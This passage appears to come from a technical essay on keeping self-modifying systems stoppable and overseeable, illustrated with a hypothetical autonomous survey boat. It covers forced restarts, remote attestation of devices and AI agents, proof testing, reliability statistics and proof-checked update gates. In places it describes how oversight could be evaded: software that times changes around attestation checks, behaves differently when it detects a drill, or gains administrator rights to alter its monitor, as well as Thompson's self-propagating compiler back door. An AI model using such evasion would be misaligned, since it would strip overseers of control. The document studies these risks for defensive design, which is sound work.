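Setting q = 0.95 gives the chance that a genuine stop gets enough signatures, and q = 0.01 gives the chance that a thief has enough keys to order a wrongful stop.

| Signatures required | Genuine stop succeeds | Wrongful stop possible |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder's | 0.95 | 1% |
| One of three | 0.9999 | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.993 | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.857 | 0.0001% |

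Requiring two of three signatures instead of one makes wrongful stops about a hundred times less likely, but raises the chance of a missed stop from one in 8,000 to about one in 140. The survey boat could require one signature to stop and two to restart. Genuine stops would then succeed 99.99% of the time, and a thief would have only a 0.03% chance of being able to restart the boat with a diver at the propeller.

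Requiring every signature is a bad rule for a stop command, because one lost key can block it. In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), decrypting the result required all three trustees' shares of the key. One trustee lost theirs, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. Turner reports that the association then adopted a two-of-three rule.

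The calculation assumes that the keyholders fail independently. If all three use the same phone network and it is down 1% of the time, requiring one of three keys gives about 0.990 and requiring two gives about 0.983, so the looser rule loses most of its advantage. One successful attack on a shared login system could also expose all three keys at once. Because k is a stored setting, an update that changed it from two to one would undo the protection without changing any key.

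### Replacing an algorithm that the system cannot change

These are all reasons to build the check into hardware, with the public key and the algorithm in the wiring or in read-only memory, as in Petrie's design for AI chips. A self-modifying system then cannot weaken the check, but nobody can repair it either, which is a problem because algorithms sometimes fail.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so even a chip that implements an affected algorithm perfectly has been vulnerable since it was made. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use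 different mathematics and were also designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so the survey boat's engineers cannot tell from the announcement whether their signatures are vulnerable.

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency singling out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the small parts of a device that everything else relies on, because their algorithms may be hard to update during the device's life. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's advice, which includes planning to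 replace hardware and buying systems with enough spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an online discussion, Ounsworth (2025) proposed the phrase "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for devices whose makers decide at the factory which keys to trust.

A post-quantum algorithm may need to be replaced after it is installed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was at risk. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness depends on cryptographic agility rather than faith in any one algorithm. NIST defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware while preserving security and keeping systems running.

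Cryptographic agility allows changes to a stop check that was put in hardware to prevent them. If the box accepts a new algorithm by download, a bad download can break the check. The box also has to verify the download, and if it uses the old algorithm to do so, anyone who has broken that algorithm can sign their own replacement. The operator therefore has to switch before the old algorithm is broken, and may get no warning.

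One way to guard against a broken signature algorithm is to build in two that rest on different mathematics and have the console sign every order with both. The box could accept a stop if either signature is valid, but a restart only if both are. Someone who broke one algorithm could cause false stops, but could not restart the boat or block a genuine stop. If each algorithm independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of being broken during the boat's life, there is a 19% chance that somebody can forge a stop and a 1% chance that somebody can forge a restart.

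Hash-based signatures, which manufacturers already use for firmware, would be a natural choice for one of the two because they rely on few mathematical assumptions. In the common versions, though, each key can sign only a limited number of messages, and the signer must never use the same internal number twice. A console restored from an old backup could reuse a number, so the counter problem would also occur on shore.

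The other way is to put the check on a small card behind a physical lock, so that only people can change the algorithm. As with a locked stop program, someone then has to visit every machine, which is impossible for a spacecraft. If each swap took an hour, replacing the cards in a fleet of ten thousand boats would take about five person-years, and each boat would run the old algorithm until a technician reached it.

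## Forcing a restart and checking what is running

By the time an operator wants to stop the survey boat, its main computer may be running a bad patch, a version it wrote itself, or an intruder's code. The sealed box can still cut the motor, but that software stays on board and may reject every repair the operator sends. To get the boat working again without a technician, the operator needs a way to replace the software that the software can't block.

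### Dominance

Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, gave this ability a name in 2019. A controller dominates a device if it can choose any program and force the device to run it within a bounded time. Let t(s, p) be the time from the controller's decision until the device runs program p, when the device's software is in state s at the moment of the decision. Dominance requires a fixed limit B such that

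t(s, p) ≤ B

for every program p and every state s, including states that nobody foresaw. The controller doesn't have to work out what went wrong first.

Dominance includes a kind of stop, because the controller can choose a program that only keeps the machine in its safe state. For a city's traffic lights, Xu and colleagues suggest a limit of one hour and a temporary program that flashes red. An hour is too long to protect a swimmer in front of the survey boat, so the boat would still need its sealed box.

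### How CIDER takes back control

Xu and colleagues built CIDER, a system that gives a controller dominance over small connected devices. The system needs a way to force a restart, and a start-up program that runs before anything else and launches only software the controller has approved.

CIDER forces a restart with an authenticated watchdog timer. An ordinary watchdog timer restarts a device unless the software resets the timer regularly, which catches a crashed program but not a faulty one that keeps resetting the timer. CIDER's timer can be postponed only with a ticket signed by the controller. The ticket specifies the delay in seconds and contains a nonce the timer has just generated. It works like a lease, except that the device restarts instead of halting when the time runs out. Once the timer is running, the device's software cannot switch it off or change the key the timer uses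 to check tickets.

The start-up program protects itself with latches. A latch is a lock on part of the device's storage that software can close but only a reset can open. One kind blocks writing, and another blocks reading as well. After a reset, CIDER works as follows:

1. The start-up program reads the device's secret key, derives other keys from it, and latches the secret so that no later program can read it.
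2. If a new program is waiting in storage, the start-up program checks the controller's signature, installs the new program and resets the device.
3. Otherwise it latches its own code against writing and looks for a boot ticket, the controller's signed permission to start the present software.
4. If the boot ticket is valid, it starts the timer and hands over to the main software.
5. If not, it starts the timer and runs a recovery program, which asks the controller for either a boot ticket or new software and then resets the device.

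Ordinary secure start-up refuses to run unapproved software, which can leave a distant device useless. CIDER fetches a replacement instead. Its start-up program also finishes and locks its files before the main software begins, so trusted and untrusted code do not run side by side.

The latches depend on how the board is wired. On one test board, the storage chip's reset pin wasn't connected to the processor's reset, so a closed latch would have stayed closed after a restart. The researchers soldered on a wire to connect them. On another board, software could reset the storage chip alone, which would open the latch early. The researchers added a lock that opens only with a secret number, and they hid the number behind a separate latch.

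### What the restart costs

The researchers tried CIDER on three boards and measured the time from reset until the main software started. The last column includes the time to download and install a 4-kilobyte update, so a larger update would take longer.

| Board | Approximate price | Without CIDER | With a boot ticket | Without a boot ticket | With an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | $240 | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 6.42 s | 15.6 s |
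| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | $35 | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 8.61 s | 20.8 s |
| Nucleo-L476RG | $15 | 0.01 s | 4.35 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s |

Once the software was running, fetching a ticket every minute slowed the boards by 0.28% to 0.64%. The timer ran on a separate processor that costs less than three dollars in bulk.

The limit B is longer than it appears from these figures. Suppose the timer never has more than an hour left, and the controller decides to replace the software just after issuing a ticket. The old software runs for an hour. If it already holds a boot ticket, it survives one more restart and runs for another hour. The device installs the replacement only after that, so B is a little over two hours. Xu and colleagues accept this extra restart in exchange for faster starts, and suggest a shorter timer to compensate.

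The survey boat may also keep moving while its computer restarts. If the restart takes 30 seconds and the propeller keeps driving the boat at 4 metres per second, the boat covers 120 metres with nothing steering it. The relay should therefore open whenever the computer resets. Software that is working correctly can check when the timer will run out and prepare for the restart, but faulty software may not.

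Restarting can also bring the fault back. An intruder who got in through a flaw can use it again until the controller installs a version without it. Even without an intruder, an earlier version of a self-modifying system may well make the same bad change again if it learns from the same data. The controller would do better to install a version with learning switched off until someone has found the cause.

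Xu and colleagues assume that the hardware works, that the attacker has no physical access to the device, and that the critical part of CIDER's roughly 23,000 lines of code has no exploitable flaw. They also assume that the controller is secure, which is a large assumption because anyone who took it over could install any program on every device it dominates.

CIDER's designers also assume that nobody can block the link for ever. They cite the security company Symantec, which found that fewer than 1% of network-flooding attacks in one quarter of 2015 lasted more than a day. But a day's blockage adds a day to B. For devices that must keep working offline, CIDER can start a latched "safe mode" with the network switched off. In this mode, a lift could still carry passengers, but without remote diagnostics.

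### Lazarus and the promise of unconditional recovery

A separate timer chip can be as complex as the cheap device it protects. In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) moved the timer into TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors with memory that ordinary software cannot access. Their system, Lazarus, needs no extra hardware, but the timer shares a processor with the software it restarts.

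Lazarus also blocks ways to prevent recovery that don't involve changing the timer's program. Software could put the processor into a deep sleep that stops the timer's clock, or write to the storage chip so often that it wears out and cannot hold replacement software. Lazarus routes all such requests through the protected mode, which blocks the dangerous ones. A bug could cause either problem as easily as an attacker could, so these guards are also useful for self-modifying systems. Someone has to choose the limits for each device, because a write limit that suits a thermometer might trigger a restart on a boat that saves sonar data.

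On a low-cost NXP microcontroller, Lazarus added about 1.4 seconds to a normal start, and a start that installed a 58-kilobyte update took under 16 seconds. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time, and fetching one every hour used 0.01%.

In *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (2021), Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues extended dominance to machines that several companies share, so that each company can recover its own software without resetting everyone else's. Their prototype relies on about 600,000 lines of trusted code, and they note that remote recovery is lost if an attacker compromises that code.

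Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024), in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, found that neither system unconditionally guarantees recovery from a compromise of the main software, although both were presented as doing so. Someone who interferes with the tickets on their way to or from the device can make it restart repeatedly, so that it does almost no useful work. A flaw in the device's own software can have the same effect by preventing it from fetching tickets. In both cases the controller can detect only that the tickets have failed, not whether the network or the software needs repair.

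Atiiq and Gehrmann's repair keeps a fuller record of what happened before each restart. If the main software failed to renew its ticket, the device next starts a small, separate program that tries to renew it. Success suggests that the main software is at fault, and the controller can send an update. If the small program also fails, the problem is probably the network, and the device enters a minimal mode in which it does only essential work and needs no tickets. The controller can also attach an order to each ticket, such as "restart" or "stay in minimal mode". They call the result "best effort dominance".

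During an hour of interference with the link, a Lazarus device worked for 1.66% of the time and the new design for 99.95%, if minimal mode counts as working. That is a good result for a temperature sensor, but a device in minimal mode keeps running without permission, so the controller cannot stop it by withholding tickets. If the survey boat's minimal mode were slow surveying, anyone with a jammer could keep it surveying. Its minimal mode would have to be a safe state, such as lying at anchor.

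The paper, reprinted in Atiiq's *Principles and solutions for improved availability and code vulnerability detection* (2025), reports no known real-world use of CIDER, Lazarus or the repaired design. One reason it gives is that peripherals and protected modes differ between manufacturers, so engineers would have to adapt the system to each device.

### From challenge to verdict

Before signing a ticket, the controller needs to know what software the device is running. In remote attestation, the device sends a cryptographic report of its software to a distant party, which checks the report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines common terms for this process on behalf of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The device is the attester, its report is evidence, and the party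 that checks the report is the verifier. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result.

The evidence is usually a set of fingerprints, or hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing any part of a file gives a different number. A corrupted program could report a false fingerprint for itself, so each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory takes the fingerprint of the boot loader, the program that loads everything else, and the boot loader takes the fingerprint of the navigation software. Nothing on the device checks the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust what the manufacturer says about it.

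The device must also be unable to sign for software that it isn't running. CIDER and Lazarus use an industry standard called DICE for this. In Lazarus, the device computes a key

K = f(S, H(M)),

where S is its permanent secret, M is the first program that can be changed, H(M) is that program's fingerprint, and f is a function that nobody can run backwards. It then latches S until the next reset. An altered M gets a different K, so it cannot sign as the approved version.

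On the survey boat, one exchange could go like this:

1. The verifier on shore sends boat 7 a fresh nonce.
2. The boat signs the nonce together with the fingerprints of its boot loader and navigation software.
3. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to a key registered for boat 7, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It compares the fingerprints with its reference values, a list of approved versions.
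5. It sends a signed verdict to the ticket server, which is the relying party here and renews the boat's ticket or lets it run out.

The relying party can also be on the device itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh verdicts on the device's health. They propose it as a defense against malware that holds a fleet of devices to ransom by preventing them from restarting.

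### Software that is never on the list

Comparing a fingerprint with a list of approved versions requires someone to approve each version in advance. If ten thousand survey boats each retrain their obstacle detector every night, they produce 3.65 million new sets of weights a year, each with its own fingerprint. The fingerprint does not show how large a change was or whether it was dangerous. If the verifier rejected every unknown fingerprint, it would stop the whole fleet on the first morning, but accepting any fingerprint the boats reported would provide no check.

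Engineers can leave the changing parts out of the fingerprint, but then it won't reveal changes to them. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this limit for settings that approved code reads when it starts. An attacker could take control through those settings while every fingerprint still matched. The controller could still replace both the code and the settings, so dominance is more useful than attestation here, provided someone detects the attack some other way.

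Another approach is to record how each version came about. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying AI agents, describes a system called AuditableLLM that logs every update to a language model, including fine-tuning and continual learning. If uₙ is the record of the nth update, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, uₙ).

Altering an old record changes every later fingerprint in the log, so a verifier who has kept the latest fingerprint can detect the alteration. If the log is unaltered, the verifier can use it to trace the present model back to an approved earlier version. But the log does not show whether any given update was safe, and it omits changes that bypassed the logging program.

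The verifier could instead check whether the software has a particular property, such as the navigation program having no permission to write to the relay. Millions of versions can share that property, so the verifier doesn't need a list that grows with each new version. Someone still has to establish that each version has the property, and proving that an update preserves it is a separate problem. If a program on the boat checks for the property, the verifier can compare that checker's fingerprint with a list, because the checker rarely changes. The result is then reliable only if the checker is.

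For a stop, it may be enough to attest only the parts that never change. On the survey boat, these are the stop program, its key list and the permissions that keep other software away from them. Their fingerprints stay the same while the navigation software changes every night. But if the stop has a hidden dependency outside this core, all the fingerprints can match even though the stop is broken. For example, the fingerprint of Viking 1's radio software might still have matched after the lander lost its antenna settings, if the fingerprint didn't cover those settings.

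The core occasionally needs repair too. Under DICE, a repair changes the core's key, so the controller then receives reports from what looks like an unknown device. Lazarus solves this with a second secret that the device and the controller share. The device uses this secret and the new core's fingerprint to compute a value that only the intended version on that device could produce. The controller can therefore tell that the device is the same one and that the repair was installed.

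### Attestation of AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents, mostly since late 2025. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an agent may run only if its model, a set of fixed tools and the fingerprint of its standing instructions match approved versions. This is the list method, so an agent that rewrote its own instructions would fail the check at its next start. The work is a simulation in which the checks run in the same process as everything else, without signed reports. If one agent passes a task to another, the system does not check the second agent.

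*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system, Omega, that reduces the computation needed for repeated checks. Omega checks the agent's code, its policy, the language model and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model). It keeps the measurements of parts it has already checked and measures only what is new. If an agent changed one adapter, Omega would not need to measure a model with billions of weights again, although someone would still have to approve the adapter.

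These checks are hard to apply to agents that reach their model over the internet. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that protected hardware suits agents that run a model locally, but that agents using a remote model would need the provider to change its servers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that most providers' services don't offer such hardware, and that an agent on attested hardware can still acquire new tools unnoticed. An agent that gained a tool for starting programs on other machines would be much harder to stop, but its model's fingerprint would stay the same.

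Attesting only the core also works for agents. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), protected hardware certifies that a known guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does, was running when the agent produced a response. The developer can keep the rest of the agent private. The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, and people chatting with the agent could request the proof. The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it catches every harmful action.

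*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks what agents on supercomputers do instead of what they consist of. Each agent gets a list of the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, with limits on data and running time. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a verifier every second. For a serious breach, AEGIS suspends the agent's job, and for a critical one it ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials.

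This method suits software that changes, because the limits come from the task and apply to every version of the agent. In tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the normal work tested. However, the limits alone caught 75% of the attacks, and detecting the rest required a list of known attack patterns. The designers also assumed that the attacker did not start with administrator rights. An agent that gained those rights might be able to change the monitor.

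### How long a report stays true

Even a perfect report shows only what was running at the time of the check. If the survey boat passes a check at noon, its software can change a second later, and the verifier won't detect the change until the next check.

The nonce proves that the boat signed the report after receiving the challenge, but the fingerprints inside may date from the last restart. A boat that has been at sea for three weeks can send a freshly signed report about the program it loaded three weeks ago, even if different code is now in its memory.

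Measuring the running software at each check helps, but can still miss a temporary change that starts and ends between checks. If checks come every T minutes and a change starts at a random time and lasts d minutes, where d is less than T, the chance that a check catches it is d/T. Hourly checks therefore have a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-minute change. Software that can predict the checks could undo the change before each one, reducing that chance to zero. Random timing prevents this, but a short change can still go unnoticed between checks.

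The start-up program can keep its report accurate for longer by setting a latch that blocks writing to the stored navigation software, so that the file that passed the check stays the same until the next restart. The boat can still modify itself, but it has to put each new version in a waiting area, where the controller can inspect and sign it before the start-up program installs it. The latch protects only stored files, and a flaw may still let an intruder change the program in memory.

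Requiring a restart for every change also slows the system down. An agent that rewrites its notes fifty times a day, with a 30-second restart each time, would spend 25 minutes a day restarting, and somebody would have to approve all fifty versions. The designer could leave the notes unlocked and latch only the code, the tools and the stop's permissions. The verifier could then confirm which program was reading the notes, but not what instructions the notes contained.

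## Evidence that the stop still works after a change

Remote attestation can confirm that the survey boat installed last night's patch correctly, but the boat may still fail to stop. Engineers can check whether the boat still stops by trying to stop it, running many such trials to estimate how often a stop fails, or proving mathematically that the patch leaves the stop path intact.

### Testing the whole stop path

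In a stop drill, the operator presses "stop" on the shore console while the boat is surveying open water. Somebody then checks whether the boat halts, how long it takes and whether it ends up in its safe state. Because the drill runs from the console to the halted boat, it tests all five links of the stop path, including any dependency that nobody has listed. For example, if a chart download has deleted the key file, the next drill fails.

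Process plants periodically run such checks, called proof tests, to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until someone needed the safety system. The term has nothing to do with mathematical proof. According to Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, the tester should simulate the dangerous condition at the sensor, watch the valve or other output device, and compare the response time with the expected one. The tester should also try every voting arrangement and check that the system fails safely when it loses its signal or its power supply. On the survey boat, that means withholding lease renewals as well as sending a stop command.

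An acknowledgement from the main software is weak evidence that the boat has stopped. If a patch has changed order 17 from "stop" to "hold this heading", as in the earlier example, the boat can accurately report that it has carried out the order while it is still moving. The operator needs a measurement that doesn't come from the main software, such as a shore radar reading or one from a meter that measures the electric current in the motor cable and reports through the sealed box.

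A badly designed test can miss part of the stop path or disable it. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official report on an explosion at an English oil depot, describes a switch that should have shut off the petrol automatically when a tank was too full. Normally the tank's floating lid rose and lifted a weight, which triggered the switch. For tests, technicians raised a lever that set off the alarm circuit without moving the lid or the weight. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, so a padlock was supposed to hold it level between tests. The contractor apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and didn't fit it, so after the periodic tests the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

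On the night of 10 December 2005 the tank's ordinary gauge stuck and the switch did nothing. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, adds that the depot had fitted this new type of switch without assessing the change, and that the switch passed maintenance tests although operating staff said it did not work. The survey boat's drills should therefore use the ordinary stop command rather than a special test mode that someone could leave switched on.

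### How often to test

A fault that arises the day after a proof test can stay hidden until the next one. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate λ and the tests are a time T apart, the chance that the stop is broken just before a test is 1 − e^(−λT), or roughly λT when that is small. On average a fault arises halfway between tests, so the average chance of failure on demand is about

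λT/2.

Green and Bell give the example of a safety system with 1.6 dangerous hidden faults per million hours. If the system is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average chance of failure is 0.0000016 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.007, or seven missed stops in a thousand. Testing every two years doubles the chance to 0.014 and puts the system in a lower safety class.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, gives several reasons why one might not. Some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, can be tested only by destroying them, and testing others would endanger workers or require shutting down the plant. If a test finds a share c of the hidden faults and a full overhaul at longer intervals T₂ finds the rest, the average becomes

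cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2.

With yearly tests and ten years between overhauls, finding 90% of the faults instead of all of them nearly doubles the average chance of failure. Finding half multiplies it by more than five. Engineers also have to estimate c, the share of faults a test finds. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) found that two methods of estimating it differed by up to 22% for partial tests of emergency shutdown valves. These tests move the valve only part of the way, and plants typically run them every six months and full tests every year.

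Yearly tests suit valves, which wear out slowly, but a patch can break a stop overnight. If each nightly patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the stop, the invented figure used earlier, then the chance that the stop is broken, averaged over the year, is about 16% with yearly drills and about 0.35% with weekly drills. A drill after every patch, before the boat leaves harbour, would catch any damage that shows up in harbour, but it would not show that the new obstacle detector takes all the processor time when it has fifty swimmers to track.

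### 2,995 stops without a failure

A successful drill shows that the stop can work, but not how often it fails. To show by testing alone that a stop meets the rocket ranges' standard of 0.999 reliability with 95% confidence, engineers need so many successful trials that a system with a failure rate of one in a thousand would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. If the trials are independent, that chance is 0.999ⁿ after n trials, so

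n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740.

At five minutes each, 2,995 drills would take one boat more than ten days of nonstop testing, so a boat that installs a patch every night would never finish testing one version. Ten thousand boats with identical software could complete the drills in an evening, but not if each boat had retrained its own obstacle detector, because they would no longer be testing the same software.

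The trials also have to resemble real emergencies. Repeating a drill 2,995 times in the same calm harbour mostly repeats one test, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that treating tests as independent can make an assessment far too optimistic. The calculation also fails if the software can detect a drill and behaves differently during it.

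A perfect test record is weak evidence that a long series of future stops will all succeed. Suppose that before the tests, engineers considered every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n successes, the chance that the next n stops all work is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After 2,995 successful drills, the chance that the next 2,995 stops all work is therefore only about one half.

Some systems require a failure rate too low to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered other methods, including models that extrapolate from past bug fixes, calculations from a system's structure, and evidence of good engineering practice. They argued in the early 1990s that even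 a combination of these was not enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate very high reliability this way. A target of 0.999 is much lower, and engineers can test for it if the stop stays the same for long enough.

### How much of the evidence survives an update

Under standard statistical methods, any change to the software resets the count of past trials to zero. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that these methods require the failure probability to be the same in the future as it was during the trials. Starting again seems wasteful when a patch corrects one spelling mistake on a screen.

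But it is easy to give the old evidence too much weight. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that engineers who start from their beliefs about the old version's reliability when judging the new one can be too optimistic, even if they are certain the new version is more reliable.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the old stop program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten. The new program is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails one time in a hundred, so it is never worse. It then passes 100 trials. An engineer who starts from the old program's odds will reason that a program that fails one time in ten would almost certainly have failed by now, and will estimate the chance of failure next time at about one in 376,000. But a program that fails one time in a hundred has a 37%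 chance of passing 100 trials, so the correct figure is one in 373, about a thousand times higher.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues ask how confident an engineer is that the update did no harm, however reliable the old version really was. Call this confidence φ. Let p be the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε a lower one that the engineer has some prior reason to think each version achieves. If the old version had an unlimited record without failures and the new one has passed n trials, the engineer's confidence that the new version meets the requirement is at least

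φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With no new trials (n = 0), this equals φ, the engineer's confidence that the update was harmless. Even a perfect record for the old version guarantees no more confidence than that in the new one. With φ = 0.9, p = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it takes 830 new trials to reach 95% confidence. That is far fewer than 2,995, though the comparison is rough because the two calculations define confidence differently.

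The words "however reliable the old version really was" matter because in earlier work the engineer needed only, say, 90% confidence averaged over every possible level of reliability. The remaining 10% of doubt might all lie in cases where the old version was nearly perfect and the new one was worse. A long run of successes makes those cases more likely, so beyond a certain point, more good evidence about the old version lowered confidence in the new one.

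Adding a second independent monitor that can also trigger the stop meets the stricter condition, because the new system fails to stop only where the old one would have failed too. A patch that makes the boat faster doesn't meet it, because improving performance doesn't necessarily improve safety.

If engineers are 95% sure that each nightly patch is harmless, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 49% sure after fourteen patches that none did harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave the general problem of repeated changes to later work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles. Operators release the software in stages, and the longer it runs without failure, the further ahead they can predict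 safe operation. A new version of the boat's software might first go to ten boats in open water, then reach the rest of the fleet as its failure-free record grew. If a new version arrives every night, though, none runs long enough to justify a wider release.

### Invariants and update gates

A mathematical proof can cover situations that no trial has tested. It usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. For the survey boat, one invariant could be that only the stop program can write to the relay, the key list and its own memory.

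Let I(m) mean that the invariant holds when the boat runs software m. If it holds for the first version, and if every permitted update from m to m′ satisfies

I(m) ⇒ I(m′),

then it holds for every later version, after ten thousand patches as surely as after one. Doubts do not accumulate from patch to patch as they do with statistical evidence, provided the proofs and their assumptions are right.

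An update gate is a small program that installs a change only if a proof comes with it. It could work like this:

1. The author of the update, whether a person or the boat's own software, also writes a proof that the update preserves the invariant.
2. The gate checks every line of the proof against fixed rules of logic.
3. It checks that the proof is about the exact file waiting to be installed.
4. If both checks succeed, it installs the update. Otherwise the present version keeps running.

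The gate doesn't depend on trusting the author, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. Donaldson (2026) argues in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that this suits AI models well, because a mistake in a proof wastes time but cannot get past a sound checker. The invariant also has to protect the gate. Otherwise one update could replace the gate, and the next could open up the relay.

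Critical functions must also survive when software is replaced while the machine is running. *A formal approach for correct-by-construction system substitution* (2014) examines this for replacements that do the same as the old system, less or more. The new system may start from scratch or take over the old one's state. If an update replaces the boat's stop program, that state includes the counter that protects against replayed orders.

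A software change can also make the invariant itself false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes this happening to a garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The original proof assumed that older objects in memory never point to younger ones. A new feature let programs alter older objects, so the assumption no longer held. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, proposed a weaker invariant that allows such pointers as long as the collector has a record of them.

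The proof checker accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found the old assumption still in the specification that linked the theorem to the actual program. The checker had worked correctly, because every step of the proof followed from its assumptions. For the survey boat, a proof might assume that all the navigation software runs on board. If the software later started a second navigator ashore, the proof would still be valid but would no longer describe the whole system.

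### Rice's theorem

Could a gate examine any update at all and decide whether it preserves the stop? Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation from the 1950s, shows that it could not, given three premises:

1. An update can be any program.
2. Whether it preserves the stop depends on what it does when it runs, and some updates preserve the stop while others don't.
3. The gate must give a correct yes or no for every update.

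The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can work out, for every program Q, whether Q will eventually finish. For any Q, someone could write an update that runs Q harmlessly in the background and deletes the boat's key list if Q finishes. The update preserves the stop only if Q runs for ever, so the gate would have to accept it if Q runs for ever and reject it if Q finishes. The gate cannot exist, because its decisions would show whether any given Q finishes, contradicting Turing's result.

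Strictly, the first premise is false for a real boat, because its memory is finite and a checker could in theory check every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this rarely helps. It is more practical to relax the second premise by checking the update's permissions instead of its behaviour. A gate can easily reject any update that requests write access to the relay, including one that would never use it.

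The third premise is stronger than safety requires. A gate that rejects every update it cannot prove safe will never install a harmful one, as long as the proof rules and the invariant are right, but it will also reject some harmless ones. Donaldson describes the same trade-off in automatic verification tools, which simplify a program to make it manageable and then raise false alarms.

Wrongly rejecting a patch can do damage if the patch would have closed a security hole, but its author can often rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe. Rice's theorem allows this because it rules out only a method that works for every program. A program can still be designed so that its safety can be proved.

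### Trusting the tools

Engineers usually write and check software as source code, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could undermine any check of the source. The compiler in his attack recognises the Unix login program and secretly adds a back door. It also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler built from it. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source. Anyone who reads it finds nothing wrong, but the back door reappears each time someone rebuilds the compiler and the login program.

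Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of checking the source protects against untrusted code. An assembler, a loader or processor microcode could also change a program after its source has been checked. The same risk applies to a self-modifying system that builds its own updates. If the survey boat's software can alter the compiler, the gate may check a sound proof about one program and then install another. Either the software must be unable to alter the compiler and the proof checker, or the proof must be about the final machine instructions.

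Accidental bugs in the tools can also invalidate a guarantee. Donaldson reports that random testing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a program that analyses C code. It also exposed errors in commercial tools that chip designers use to check that two designs are equivalent, and some of those errors let the tools accept false claims. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs pose much danger in practice. They matter more for an update gate, because software that keeps trying new versions of itself could hit one by chance. A small checker has fewer places for such bugs to occur.

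### Proving everything again, or keeping the stop separate

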